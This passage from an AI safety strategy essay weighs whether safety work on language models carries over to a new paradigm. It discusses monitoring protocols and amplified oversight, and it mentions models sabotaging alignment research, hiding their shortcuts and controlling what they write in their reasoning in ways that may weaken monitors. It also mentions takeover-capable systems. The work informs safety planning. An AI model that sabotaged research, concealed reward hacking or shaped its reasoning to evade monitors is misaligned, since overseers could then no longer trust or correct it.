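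Particular abilities can also emerge unexpectedly even when average progress is smooth. Ngo and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes found measures on which a seemingly sudden ability had grown steadily, but usually only after the ability had appeared.

Byrnes expects even less warning from a new paradigm. He thinks nobody would release a brain-like system, or even use it inside a company, before it was capable of taking over, so there would be no customers to report strange behaviour and no record of small incidents to study. This is possible, but it depends on his premise that the last stretch of research will be very short. If a clumsy and expensive version came first, as Greenblatt expects, developers would see some of the problems in it.

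### Whether work on today's systems would carry over

In DeepMind's safety plan, Shah and colleagues write that if progress stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but the danger would also shrink. A shift from current methods to a new paradigm would be worse, because many of the plans in the paper "will no longer be appropriate".

Some parts of Shah and colleagues' approach would probably be useful even for a new kind of system. Amplified oversight, in which AI helps people judge actions that they couldn't judge unaided, should work for any system that learns from judgements of its actions. In monitoring, a system that uses few resources watches everything and passes the most suspicious cases to a check that uses more. This requires only that someone can observe actions and stop them in time. Other parts look less likely to work. Shah and colleagues want models that can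 estimate their own uncertainty accurately, so that developers know which cases to train on or inspect. A new kind of system might be bad at this, or developers might need entirely different tools to read its estimates.

Their main defence is that nobody can design effective safety measures without some picture of how developers will build AI. They also want measures that a company could put in place at any time, in case AGI arrives early. Like Christiano's case for working on prosaic AGI, this defence requires only a substantial chance that current methods will lead to AGI.

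Today's systems could also help make their successors safe. Shah and colleagues expect AI that developers have already aligned to do much of the later alignment research, eventually better than people could. They say that merely containing a model isn't enough, because it could sabotage research that people find hard to check. Trustworthy language models would be valuable even if language models never led to AGI, since they could help align whatever replaced them. This argument is weaker if the replacement arrives suddenly and leaves little time for such research.

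Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance expect a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. He objects to this imbalance, but not to work on language models, and says he wouldn't want to discourage anyone from preparing for the possibility that these models reach superintelligence.

Whether this balance is wrong depends partly on how productive work on an unknown paradigm can be. For illustration, take Greenblatt's 65 percent as the chance that language models are the key method, and suppose that the value of research grows with the square root of effort. If work on both possibilities is equally productive, about 22 percent of people should work on alternatives. If work on alternatives produces half as much value for the same effort, because nobody yet knows what the system will look like, the figure falls to about 7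 percent. The present balance is therefore defensible only to someone who thinks that work on an unknown method achieves much less than work on language models.

### Why "language models or not" is too coarse

People on both sides of this debate tend to sort future AI into language models and everything else, which leaves out much of what matters for risk. Google's two training runs both produced language models, but one model became less open about its shortcuts and the other didn't. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant test didn't exist yet. He finds that Gemini models are generally better at this than OpenAI's. A monitor might therefore deserve more trust at one company than at another, even though both make large language models.

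The categories also overlap. A language model that kept updating itself after release would raise some of the same worries as a brain-like system, since its goals could change after the last safety test. A brain-like system that learned from a library of human writing might share some of a language model's habits. Byrnes accepts a version of this point. He notes that the features that might lead him to expect next-paradigm AI to be dangerous might also lead someone who expects language models to succeed to worry about future language models.

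It would be more useful to forecast the system's features: whether it will keep learning after release, what will grade it, whether the grader will see its reasoning, whether it will reason in readable text, whether it will begin by imitating people, and how much compute its training will take. Each of these bears on a particular risk. To take an example with invented numbers, a company that plans to rely on written reasoning might estimate a 70 percent chance that the first AGI will reason in text and, if it does, a 60 percent chance that its training will leave the text honest. The company would then have a 42 percent chance of having readable, honest reasoning to work with. A manager could learn from this estimate that the company needed a second safeguard, which she couldn't learn from a forecast of "AGI by deep learning in 2032".

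If a forecaster describes systems by too many features, the original trade-off returns. The forecaster can limit the list to features that would change what somebody does. The number of layers in a network matters to its designers but doesn't affect any of the five claims above. Whether the grader can see the model's reasoning matters a great deal, and a company can decide this itself rather than try to predict it.
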